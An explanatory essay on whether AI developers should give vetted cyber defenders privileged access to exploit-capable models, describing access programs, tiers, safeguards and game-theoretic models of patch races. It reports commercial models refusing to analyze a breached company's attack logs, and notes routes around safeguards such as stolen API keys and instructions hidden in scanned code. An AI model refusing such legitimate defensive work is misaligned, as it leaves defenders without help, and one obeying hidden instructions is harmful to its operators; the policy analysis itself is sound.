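# Should frontier developers give defenders privileged access to dangerous cyber capabilities?

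## What defenders would be given, and why it is disputed

The most capable AI models can read a program's code, find security flaws, and write working attacks that exploit them. Frontier developers, the companies that train these models, must decide who may use that ability. In April 2026 one of them, Anthropic, began giving selected organizations Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the public, for defensive work under its program Project Glasswing. OpenAI offers vetted security teams versions of its models that refuse fewer cyber requests. Both programs grant privileged access, which means that vetted defenders get a stronger model than the public gets, or the same model with fewer cyber restrictions. Defenders range from the engineers who maintain Windows to a hospital's small IT department and the independent researcher who reports flaws from home.

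### One flaw, from discovery to installation

Suppose a photo app, an office printer and a hospital's scan archive all use the same small library, a reusable piece of code, to open image files. Each file begins with a number that gives the length of its caption. The library sets aside 256 bytes of memory for the caption, then copies in as many bytes as the number specifies without checking that they fit. A 4,000-byte caption therefore overwrites whatever is next to it in memory. This mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone break its security. Until a fix exists, it is also a zero-day, a term security researchers use for both an unfixed vulnerability and an attack that exploits it.

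For years the standard automated method for finding bugs was fuzzing, in which a tool feeds the library millions of random files and records which ones crash it. A language model works more like a human reviewer. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's procedure. The model first rates each file of the code from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. Separate copies of the model then examine the promising files for possible bugs, run the program to test them, and write reports on those they confirm. A final copy filters out bugs too minor to matter.

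The report comes with a proof of concept, here an image file that makes the library crash. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) says that a proof of concept confirms that the flaw exists, weeds out false alarms and gives an idea of the severity. A crash proves that someone can reach the bug, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, but not that anyone can do harm with it.

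To do harm, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code or a method that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. To build one for the image library, the attacker chooses the overflowing bytes so that they change a particular value in memory. That change lets the attacker read and write memory elsewhere, and so bypass the protections in modern operating systems. Finally, the program runs the attacker's own instructions, which gives whoever sent the image control of the hospital's archive.

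The finder can tell the library's maintainers privately and publish the flaw after a fix or a deadline, which is called coordinated disclosure. Some software makers pay outsiders a reward, called a bug bounty, for such reports. She can also sell an exploit to an exploit broker, a firm that buys exploits and resells them, usually to governments. When the US government finds a flaw itself, it uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose it or keep it secret. Someone else may find the same flaw independently, which is called rediscovery. The more likely rediscovery is, the less it helps to keep the flaw secret.

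If she reports it, the maintainers write a patch, a software change that removes the vulnerability, in this case a line that compares the caption's length with 256. They test and release it, and the flaw gets a CVE, an entry in the public international list of known vulnerabilities. The patch protects only the machines it is installed on. The photo app may update itself within days, but the printer's maker has to build the new library into its own software first, and the hospital waits for a night when it can take the archive offline. Companies with automated updates wait too. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) uses as a reference a Windows schedule in which a patch takes seven days to go out to 90 percent of a company's enrolled devices, and the forced restart comes only on day 11.

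During this patch gap, attackers can use the patch itself to find the flaw. They compare the old code with the new and see the added length check. Security researchers call a flaw at this stage an N-day. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the patch. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of how long to hold such models back, assumes that defenders have more steps to complete than attackers, who can either exploit a flaw they found themselves or skip discovery and work backwards from someone else's patch.

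### Why the same skill serves both sides

Maintainers often receive more reports than they can handle, so they want to fix the dangerous flaws first. To show that the caption bug should be among them, an honest finder usually has to write most or all of the exploit, as an attacker would. Estimates of a flaw's danger made without an exploit can be badly wrong. Xiao and colleagues gave 21 patches for the core of Windows to Mythos Preview, and the model took full control of the machine through one flaw that Microsoft had rated "Exploitation Unlikely".

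Repairing software draws on the same understanding of the code as attacking it. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to attack software. The skill came with general gains in coding and reasoning, which made the model better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities. A developer therefore has no simple way to teach a model defensive skills without also teaching it offensive ones.

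The wording of a request also does not show whether its purpose is defensive. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A library's maintainer might type that, but so might someone who has no right to the code and plans to attack the people who run it.

### Four ways to release a model

| Option | What the public gets | What vetted defenders get |
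|---|---|---|
| Release to all | The full model | The full model |
| Release to all with safeguards | The model plus safeguards | The model plus safeguards |
| Privileged access | A weaker model, or the same one plus safeguards | A stronger model, or the same one with fewer restrictions |
| Release to none | Nothing | At most, warnings about flaws that the developer finds |

Safeguards are refusals, automatic filters and monitoring that block or record dangerous cyber requests. They work only while the developer runs the model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so once a developer publishes one, the developer can no longer control its safeguards or who has access to it, and cannot take it back.

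Developers mix these options. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It ran on the Mythos model but passed queries on risky topics to an older, weaker model, according to Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) defends a similar mix of broad release with safeguards and extra permissions for verified users. It argues that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model.

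These filters also block defenders. After a break-in, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, asked several of the strongest commercial models, including Fable 5, to analyze its logs. The logs were full of attack code, and the models refused, according to ORF America's *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem*. The company instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines.

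The 2025 report *Asymmetry by Design* set out a general scheme before Project Glasswing began. The scheme, which it calls differential access, shapes who can use advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an edge. The report distinguishes three approaches and recommends stricter ones for more capable models.

- Promote access: the developer opens the model to everyone or actively pushes it to defenders, with early access or financial help. This suits models whose cyber skills add little risk.
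- Manage access: users get as much as their standing warrants. In the report's sample tiers, a maker of a major operating system may automate whole attacks. A smaller vetted firm or researcher may write a proof of concept but may not plan a campaign against a particular target, and everyone else gets a model with safeguards.
- Deny by default: only a handful of defenders get in. The report reserves this for models that could, for example, give a poorly equipped criminal the powers of a state.

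None of the three approaches denies defenders the model's capabilities entirely. Even under the strictest, the developer can keep the model in-house and offer its work as a service, for instance by staging a state-level attack on a company and telling it what failed. The report warns that total denial could create an "offensive overhang", in which a hostile state builds or steals a comparable model and attacks defenders who have never worked with one.

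*Asymmetry by Design* sorts defenders by maturity, meaning how secure they are and how readily they can adopt new tools, and by criticality, meaning how much depends on them. Keystone defenders, such as Apple, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, rank high on both. Low-maturity critical actors, such as many operators of power and water systems, are just as critical but have decades-old equipment and few AI specialists, so the report advises reaching them mainly through the firms that supply and protect them. Force multipliers are independent researchers, bug bounty hunters and academics. They are skilled but numerous and hard to oversee, and the report predicts that they will be among the first to lose access if a model's abilities jump. It also suggests that developers could agree on a standard period, perhaps 90 days, for major software makers to search their own products for vulnerabilities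 with a new tool.

### Measuring who is ahead

Whether any of this helps depends on the offense-defense balance, which compares what attackers must spend to succeed with what defenders must spend to stop them. The idea comes from military studies, and Garfinkel and Dafoe applied it to computer security in 2019, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025). In a hypothetical case where breaking into the hospital costs $50,000 and preventing the break-in costs $200,000, the ratio is 1 to 4. A model that halves both costs does not change the ratio. But if the attacker's cost falls to $5,000 and the hospital's falls only to $150,000, because its staff must still test and install every patch, the ratio becomes 1 to 30. The hospital is then in a weaker position even though its own costs fell.

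Nobody can observe this ratio directly. The exploit is the easiest part to price. Xiao and colleagues paid about $2,000 in model use for each full Windows exploit. But an attacker must also pick targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, and the defenders' costs fall on everyone who has to install the patch. Analysts therefore use indirect measures, such as the share of exploited flaws that attackers used before a fix existed, or the time from a flaw's disclosure to the first attack.

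These counts are ambiguous. *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (Healey and Jain, 2025) cites Google's figures for the years before models like Mythos. Zero-days rose from about 62 percent of exploited vulnerabilities in 2020 to 70 percent in 2023, and the time to exploit a newly disclosed flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to five in 2023. Healey and Jain read both trends as signs of better defense, because when companies patch faster, old flaws stop working and attackers have to buy new ones and use them quickly. But the same trends would appear if exploits had become cheaper to write, and only the relative cost would distinguish the two explanations. The zero-day count also depends on detection, since a zero-day is usually recorded when somebody catches an attacker using it. Healey and Jain found that incidents and losses were mostly still rising.

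Privileged access could improve one measure of security and worsen another. If admitted defenders find and patch a thousand old flaws, attackers have fewer zero-days to use, and the share of attacks that use zero-days may fall. But attackers can also learn from each patch where the flaw was, so the time from disclosure to attack may shrink.

### The case for and the case against

Anthropic's case for privileged access begins with the fact that few people can write a difficult exploit. Cheng and colleagues give the model's skill at this as a main reason for its restricted release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) warns that such capabilities will soon reach people who have no commitment to using them safely, and in May 2026 Cheng and colleagues expected models of that level to be widely available within six to twelve months. Greg Brockman makes a similar forecast for OpenAI in *The Defender's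 Window*, expecting typical attackers to change over months. Until then, defenders have a capability that attackers lack, and the case assumes that they can use this head start to repair the most important software. Carlini and colleagues add that fuzzers also once raised fears of helping attackers but became a standard tool of defense. The researchers expect language models to do the same in the long run, after a rough transition.

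In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Joshua Saxe, a security industry veteran, rejects the premise behind privileged access. Saxe argues that attackers already get into most networks when they choose to, and that if a shortage of zero-days had been holding them back, AI tools would by now have caused a visible surge in break-ins. Defenders are the ones short of labor, and Saxe thinks they gain most when engineers, students and hobbyists can all build on the best models. Saxe, too, cites fuzzing as a precedent, but for openness from the start.

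Other critics accept that the capability is dangerous but doubt that restricting it helps much. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. It concludes that restriction works only briefly and draws money and attention away from patching, though it allows that a temporary limit may have been right for the first model of its kind. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that smaller models inside well-built systems could match much of what Mythos does, and that open models give defenders the same class of tools that attackers can get. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* warns that a clampdown on open-weight models could leave defenders less prepared. Both sides expect the capability to spread fast, but Anthropic takes that as a reason to give selected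 defenders access quickly, while Stimson takes it as a reason to put the effort elsewhere.

Another objection is that the developer chooses who gets access. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Bruce Schneier and David Lie call it sensible to let the largest vendors patch first, but they object to one private company deciding which infrastructure is protected first. They add that about fifty organizations cannot replace the specialists who know medical devices or industrial controls, and they want wider access for such specialists, still under rules. OpenAI likewise thinks it neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The programmer Armin Ronacher argues that Anthropic profits from restricting its models and presents some of those restrictions as safety measures.

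Four questions come out of these premises, and the choice among the release options depends on their answers.

Anthropic's argument depends on privileged access giving defenders a real lead over what attackers can get from public models, open-weight models and their own experts. If Saxe is right, there is little or no lead to protect.

*Do defenders turn access into installed fixes?* However early someone finds the caption bug, the hospital remains at risk until the archive runs the new library. Anthropic's own *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the bottleneck is verifying, disclosing and patching flaws.

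A stolen password or a dishonest employee could give an attacker the stronger model while most of the attacker's potential victims still lack it. *Asymmetry by Design* predicts that defenders with access will become targets for this reason.

*Does the gain justify the harm to those left out?* The printer's maker may be too small to be on any developer's access list, and a government can narrow the list further, as the United States did with its export order of June 2026. A public release with safeguards would reach both the printer's maker and attackers sooner. How much the attackers' earlier access matters depends on how well the safeguards hold and how much attackers could already do.

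## How the access programs work

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each run an access program for defenders, and all three programs are less than a year old. The developers have since admitted more people, and OpenAI and Anthropic now also require stricter security from each person.

### From invitations to applications

OpenAI started the first program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, when it launched the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals who verified their identity got fewer refusals, and security teams that wanted a more permissive model could request an invitation.

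Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7 with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. One week later, OpenAI said it was extending its own program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The program's highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's general model trained to refuse less and to analyze compiled programs without their source code. The first participants named in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) were mostly financial firms and security vendors.

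Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations in June, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. In August it put Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, inside a code-scanning product for business customers. On October 6 it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had only loosened the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models, and anyone who qualifies can apply. Glasswing's members are moving into the top tier.

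OpenAI also divided its program into tiers in August, named Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. It has released a series of cyber models to approved users, most recently GPT-6 Cyber on November 5. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set. Only a small number of approved customers could use it at first, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

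Google followed in July, when it presented its own cyber model in Popa and Flynn (2026), *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*. In September it opened the Fairwind Program, which Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, describes as a limited access program for governments and trusted partners. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the program gives priority to defenders including healthcare providers and telecommunications services.

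Fairwind mostly gives defenders a head start. Its members got Gemini 4 Argon first, and without guardrails, the security journalist Eduard Kovacs reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026). The next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, also went to vetted defenders first (Kovacs, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*, 2026). Google opened it to paying developers and businesses less than two weeks later (Kovacs, *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*, 2026). That short head start is about as long as a single Windows patch takes on the schedule that Xiao and colleagues used.

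The developers also subsidize defensive work, mostly with credits for using their models:

| Developer | Support for defenders in 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, February | $10 million in credits; early recipients included the security firms Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits |
| Anthropic, April | Up to $100 million in credits for Glasswing participants, and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations |
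| OpenAI, June | Paid security researchers, credits and tools for open-source projects, through an initiative called Patch the Planet |
| Anthropic, August | $35 million in credits for organizations that help secure open-source software |

Credits pay for scans and draft patches, but not for the time volunteers spend reviewing them. Few people are available to do that work. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that in 94 percent of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90 percent of the code added in a year. Patch the Planet tries to reduce maintainers' workload by paying outside researchers to check reports and remove duplicates before a maintainer sees them.

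### The privilege is now mainly permission

In April, Glasswing's members had a stronger model than anyone outside could use. The main difference now is in the safeguards. Anthropic said in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is on general release with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Approved defenders get Mythos, with cyber safeguards that Anthropic loosens according to their tier. Their model is therefore no more skilled than the public's, but it will carry out more cyber tasks.

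OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difference between access levels with a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. When a user asks for a working exploit, the public version of GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a scanner that checks for affected versions. For a user with trusted access, the same model writes a vulnerable test server and an exploit that works against it. If that user then asks it to use the flaw to run a command on a live website, it declines. Given the same request, GPT-5.5-Cyber writes the attack and tries it successfully on a local test machine. OpenAI said it had trained this first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, not more skilled.

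OpenAI trains its models to decline some requests and also runs separate filters that screen requests before and while the model answers. Daybreak Blue removes filters that block defensive work but doesn't change the model's training. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how often models complied with requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting around a login or chaining several exploits. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 percent of them under public safeguards and 2.0 percent under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offers through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 percent. The test counts only whether a model complies, so it provides little evidence of how good the answers are. It also leaves out everyday defensive work, where removing the filters probably helps most.

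OpenAI trains its cyber models further on security tasks, which gives them some extra skill, but the gain is uneven. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on one benchmark, but worse at finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to the model's shorter reports.

When defenders get permission to use capabilities that the public model blocks, rather than access to a separate model, preventing misuse depends more on the public model's safeguards. In April, an outsider who wanted Mythos Preview's abilities had to get into an admitted account or steal the model. With Fable 5.2, an outsider needs only a reliable way around the safeguards, because the public already has access to the model that admitted defenders use.

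### Anthropic's three tiers

Software developers who only want to review their own code, patch known flaws or sort security alerts do not need special access, because the public models can do these tasks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is for people whose legitimate work is blocked by the models' safeguards. Much of that work is penetration testing, in which a client authorizes testers to attack its systems and report what they find. Red teams do similar work but imitate a particular kind of attacker.

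| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, building attack detection, checking and ranking vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration tests and red teaming, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research on the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
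| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

No tier allows mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that knock a service offline, physical damage, extortion, election interference, or anything the user openly says is malicious. Approved users may still run into refusals for work their tier allows, though Anthropic says it is trying to reduce these.

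Defense Access would suit a company in Hugging Face's position after its break-in. A company would be wise to apply before a break-in, since even the two-day target is slow while an intruder is still inside its systems.

The line between the two lower tiers is harder on independent researchers. Individuals can get only Defense Access, which covers confirming that a flaw is real, while writing exploits requires Red Team Access. A bug bounty hunter working alone may therefore get Claude's help confirming the caption bug but not writing the exploit that would convince the maintainers.

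An individual proves their identity with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number. A company that wants Red Team Access for its own red team must show much more. It needs evidence of a working security program, such as a recognized security certificate or a paid bug bounty program at least a year old. It must name the team and its leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also show the team's skill through professional certifications, published work or an internal test report with the sensitive parts removed.

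For Specialized Access, an organization must also show that it has authority to test critical systems and list the tasks that Red Team Access does not let it do. Anthropic and the US government review each of these applications together. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects most such operators to need only Defense Access. A company can hold several tiers at once and give most of its security staff a lower one, so the 25-user limit may be less restrictive than it looks for a Glasswing member the size of Microsoft.

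Many of the security rules guard against stolen credentials. Software often reaches a model through an API key, a long password that works for whoever holds it. Anthropic requires Defense Access users to replace these keys at least every seven days, so that a stolen one soon stops working. From December 15, 2026, it will no longer accept long-lived keys in that tier, and it recommends short-lived credentials issued automatically to each application. Users will also need a login method that resists phishing, such as a hardware key. The two higher tiers already require such logins, along with company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network connections, and background checks.

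Anthropic asks organizations to formally declare that they have these controls. The declaration gives Anthropic grounds to remove a member that lied, but it does not prevent theft from a careless member.

To look for misuse, Anthropic by default keeps data on how members use the program, and people review what its automatic systems flag. However, an organization already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos models can use the program internally with nothing stored. Anthropic is also preparing to let eligible organizations store the data in cloud systems they control. These exceptions matter to banks and others with strict confidentiality duties, but they may leave Anthropic with less data to examine if an approved user turns out to be dishonest.

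### A small testing firm applies

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example hires a penetration-testing firm with six employees to attack its scan archive. The firm, rather than the hospital, should apply to Anthropic. It should request Red Team Access because the job includes writing exploits.

1. The firm needs an account on Anthropic's developer platform or its enterprise plan. A cheaper team plan would limit it to Defense Access. An administrator submits a single application for the whole firm.
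2. One credential in the firm's own name would be enough evidence, for example a recent CVE entry that credits it with finding a flaw. The firm has none, so it uses the route for smaller companies. It must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its testing services and employ at least two testers with recognized certifications. It also needs a client reference, contract or test report from the past year.
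3. The firm attests to the same security controls as a large company. For six people, the company devices, network limits and background checks may cost more effort than the evidence.
4. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but is currently taking longer. If the firm already qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that while it waits. If Anthropic turns it down, it can apply again after seven days.
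5. Approval does not switch anything on. The administrator creates a separate workspace and adds only people from the team named in the application. Every administrator counts towards the 75 users, and if an organization goes over its limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back under.

The firm can now use the model to attack its own systems, but attacking the hospital's requires another approval, for what Anthropic calls a managed service. The firm explains who operates the model and what clients receive, and a company officer signs off. Anthropic aims to answer in about a week. If Anthropic approves, the hospital will get a report that the firm's staff have reviewed, but the hospital may not give the model instructions or see its raw output.

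Even if Anthropic meets both targets, the firm waits about three weeks before it can start. That is manageable for a yearly test but too slow if the hospital calls because attackers are already exploiting a new flaw, so firms that do emergency work have good reason to apply before they need access. Anthropic also learns more from the process about who the testers are and what they did last year than about what they will do next, so it depends on monitoring for that.

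### How OpenAI's rules differ

OpenAI has two access tiers, compared with Anthropic's three, and OpenAI's tiers differ in both the model and the permissions users get. The table compares the rules as of late 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What changes with the tier | Permitted work; every tier includes Mythos models | Both the models and how often they refuse |
| Individuals | Defense Access only | Daybreak Blue only, apart from a few exceptions |
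| Individual checks | Photo ID, possibly a selfie | Identity check, age 18 or over, paid plan, hardware security key |
| Writing exploits and testing live systems | Red Team Access | Daybreak Red |
| Most restricted offer | Specialized Access, reviewed with the US government | GPT-6 Cyber, with separate approval on top of Daybreak Red |
| Services for clients | A separate approval for each service | A separate partner program |
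| Data retention | Required, with exemptions | Daybreak approval does not include an exemption |

The programs differ considerably in the models they cover. Daybreak Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and several earlier models. On GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest general model, they face the same safeguards as the public unless their organization has Daybreak Red. An independent researcher can use Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 for approved defensive work, but at OpenAI must therefore choose between the newest model with full safeguards and an older one with fewer.

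OpenAI is stricter about how individuals log in. In April it asked for a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed, according to Simon Willison's summary of OpenAI's announcement. Since October it has also required a physical security key holding a login credential that can't be copied to another device. A credential stored on a phone or in a password manager does not count. OpenAI can withdraw approval from people who disable these protections, and they must then verify their identity again. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region.

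Verification can also fail on the developer's side. OpenAI found a technical fault in its process for verifying individuals, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and asked their owners to reapply, without guaranteeing approval.

To guard against stolen keys, OpenAI also requires GPT-6 Cyber requests to come from network addresses that the organization has registered in advance. Someone who stole a key would still need to break into the organization's network or route traffic through it. Customers who want OpenAI to store nothing must set up a separate safety-processing system before using the model.

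OpenAI's rules on client work are less clear than Anthropic's. OpenAI lets approved users test systems they do not own if they have explicit permission, which seems to cover the small firm's test of the hospital. But it forbids them to extend Daybreak to customers, and it directs firms that want to build services for customers to its partner program. Its named partners include large companies such as Accenture, IBM and Cisco, and security specialists such as SpecterOps and NCC Group.

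### The model, a product, or only the findings

These programs can help defenders without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the most risk, because a malicious user can keep steering the model towards harm. The risk is much lower if users can receive only a particular output, such as a patch or an alert, though how much lower depends on what a dishonest recipient could do with it.

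The small firm's testers type their own instructions to the model and see everything it writes. A dishonest tester could point it at a stranger's network and claim to have permission, or ask for one exploit after another and sell them to an exploit broker. The safeguards against this are the banned uses, the monitoring and the threat of losing the account. They work best against people who behave unusually, but testers write exploits every day as part of their job, so little of this misuse would look unusual. A thief who took over a tester's account would be hard to spot for the same reason.

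Some defenders use the model through a constrained product, which runs it in the background for one fixed task. Claude Security, Anthropic's scanner, reads a customer's code and returns a list of flaws, each with a category, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested fix that a person must approve. The customer cannot ask the scanner to write an exploit. Anthropic lets approved firms build such products on Defense Access, but does not yet accept applications for products in which customers can instruct the model. OpenAI also lets firms in its partner program build its models into products that return selected outputs.

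A dishonest customer can still misuse the list. Claude Security is for code the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source library into their own project and scan it. If the scanner finds the caption bug before the maintainers do, the customer learns where it is and how to fix it, which is most of what an attacker learns from a patch. The customer would then have to write the exploit alone or with a less guarded model. The customer might also hide instructions to the model in the submitted code. Anthropic says it and its partners check that the model stays within its task.

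A security firm can also run the model itself and give the customer only the findings and patches. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says that the partner keeps access to the models and does not pass it to the customer. The partner agrees on the limits of the work and reviews the results. Patch the Planet offers maintainers a similar service, in which its researchers check their work before sending a report or patch.

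This arrangement gives a dishonest recipient the least to misuse. A corrupt employee at the hospital could learn of the caption bug from the firm's report and, until a fix is out, use it against the printer's maker or sell it. But the employee could not make the model search for another flaw or turn this one into an exploit. The report is still dangerous because the same library runs in many other places, so the firm has to protect it as carefully as it protects its account.

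Keeping the model away from the client also concentrates the risk in the company that does the work. A large consultancy may serve hundreds of clients through the same program, and one dishonest employee there would have both access to the model and permission to attack many networks. The client also loses flexibility. The hospital's IT staff cannot ask the scanner whether the caption bug is exploitable on their archive, or what to switch off until the patch arrives. They have to wait for the firm's answer or try a public model, whose safeguards may block the question.

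## What formal models say about a head start for defenders

Two formal models are useful for working out how much a head start helps defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws. *The Oracle's Gambit* (July 2026) uses game theory to model the release of an AI model, with a developer moving first and an attacker and a defender then each playing as well as they can. Together, the two models show which quantities matter most, but neither can predict how many break-ins a program like Glasswing prevents.

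### When both sides get better at finding flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe count zero-days, which in their model are flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not. The defender stands for everyone who wants the software patched. Suppose the software contains N flaws, and each unit of effort turns up one of them at random. If the attacker spends A units and the defender D units, and neither spends more than N, then:

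expected zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

The attacker's expected number of zero-days is A, the number of flaws it finds, multiplied by the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. In a library with ten flaws, if both sides use 2 units, the attacker finds two flaws and the defender misses eight, so the attacker can expect 1.6 zero-days. That number rises to 2.4 when each side uses 4 units, peaks at 2.5 when each uses 5, falls to 1.6 at 8, and reaches zero at 10, when the defender has found every flaw.

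When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching mostly gives the attacker more to use. When both search a lot, the defender finds so many flaws that few are known only to the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they also found it in a model of ground invasions. A wall along half a border does little because the attacker can go around it, so extending it along the whole border far more than doubles its value.

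Releasing a tool to everyone raises both sides' effort. In the example, the attacker's expected number of zero-days rises when both sides go from 2 units of effort to 4, and falls when both go from 5 to 8. Privileged access raises only the defender's effort. If the defender goes from 2 units to 4 while the attacker stays at 2, the expected number of zero-days falls from 1.6 to 1.2. A head start therefore helps at any level of effort, but it matters most in the early phase, when releasing the tool to everyone would give the attacker more zero-days. Nobody can say for certain which phase the world is in, because the number of flaws in real software is unknown.

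The formula assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. Two people running the same AI model may well find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap helps the defender. In the extreme case, where both sides find the same flaws in the same order, an attacker who spends no more than the defender gets no zero-days. Overlap makes a public release less dangerous if defenders run the searches. But it also makes a head start more valuable, because the flaws that Mythos Preview found for Apple in spring would be the same ones it later found for a criminal.

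A more serious limitation is that, in this model, a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, the hospital's archive stays open to attack until somebody installs the patch. If a fifth of all machines never get their patches, all ten flaws still work on those machines even after the defender has found every one, and further searching doesn't change that. Garfinkel and Dafoe give an example from missile defense in which defenders cannot cover everything. Some missiles always get past, so if both sides double their missiles, the number of hits doubles as well.

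### The race to fix one flaw

*The Oracle's Gambit* focuses on installation. Its game runs for 48 one-week rounds and begins with flaws that neither side has found.

1. The developer chooses a window, W. The defender gets the new AI model at once, and the attacker gets it W weeks later, when it becomes public. A window of zero is a release to all. The developer can also withhold the model from both sides, which is a release to none.
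2. The attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit. After that, the attacker can use the exploit every week.
3. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it.
4. Users install the patch slowly. The researchers took 63 days, the software sector's average time to repair a flaw, and assumed that installation spreads evenly over those nine weeks.
5. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also work backwards from it to an exploit without having found the flaw.

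Each week of attack does damage in proportion to the machines that remain unpatched. Each side can attempt one action a week, and the attempt succeeds with a probability that depends on which AI model that side has. If it fails, the player can try again the next week. Shipping always succeeds and takes one week. The researchers estimated the other probabilities for five models, including Mythos Preview and its predecessor in the game, Claude Opus 4.6:

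| Action | Chance per week with Opus 4.6 | Chance per week with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw (either side) | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Build an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Work back from a patch | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Write a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test a patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

Mythos improves every step, but it improves exploit-building most. The average wait for a step is one divided by its weekly chance of being completed. An attacker with Mythos needs an average of 3.23 weeks (1/0.31) to find the flaw and 3.85 weeks (1/0.26) to build the exploit, or about 7.1 weeks in total. A defender with Mythos needs 3.23 weeks to find the flaw, 3.23 to write the patch, 2.70 to test it and one to ship it, or about 10.2 weeks in total. Full installation takes until week 19.

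The same sums for other combinations show what a head start changes:

| Who has Mythos | Exploit ready | Patch ships | Chance that the exploit comes first | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | Week 7.1 | Week 10.2 | 69% | 7.6 weeks |
| Defender only | Week 11.7 | Week 10.2 | 45% | 5.0 weeks |
| Neither | Week 11.7 | Week 13.2 | 58% | 7.4 weeks |
| Attacker only | Week 7.1 | Week 13.2 | 80% | 10.4 weeks |

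The last two columns are calculated from the same weekly chances and account for variation in how long the attacker takes, since a flaw that takes eleven weeks to find on average is sometimes found in two. Exposure is the total time during which the attacker has a working exploit, weighted by the share of machines still unpatched, so a week in which half the machines have the patch counts as half a week. The figures are for one flaw and leave out the possibility that the attacker builds an exploit by studying the patch.

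Giving Mythos to the defender alone moves the defender from three weeks behind the attacker to a week and a half ahead. The attacker still finishes first in almost half of the races, and exposure falls by only about a third. Most of the remaining exposure comes from bad luck in the search and from the nine weeks of installation.

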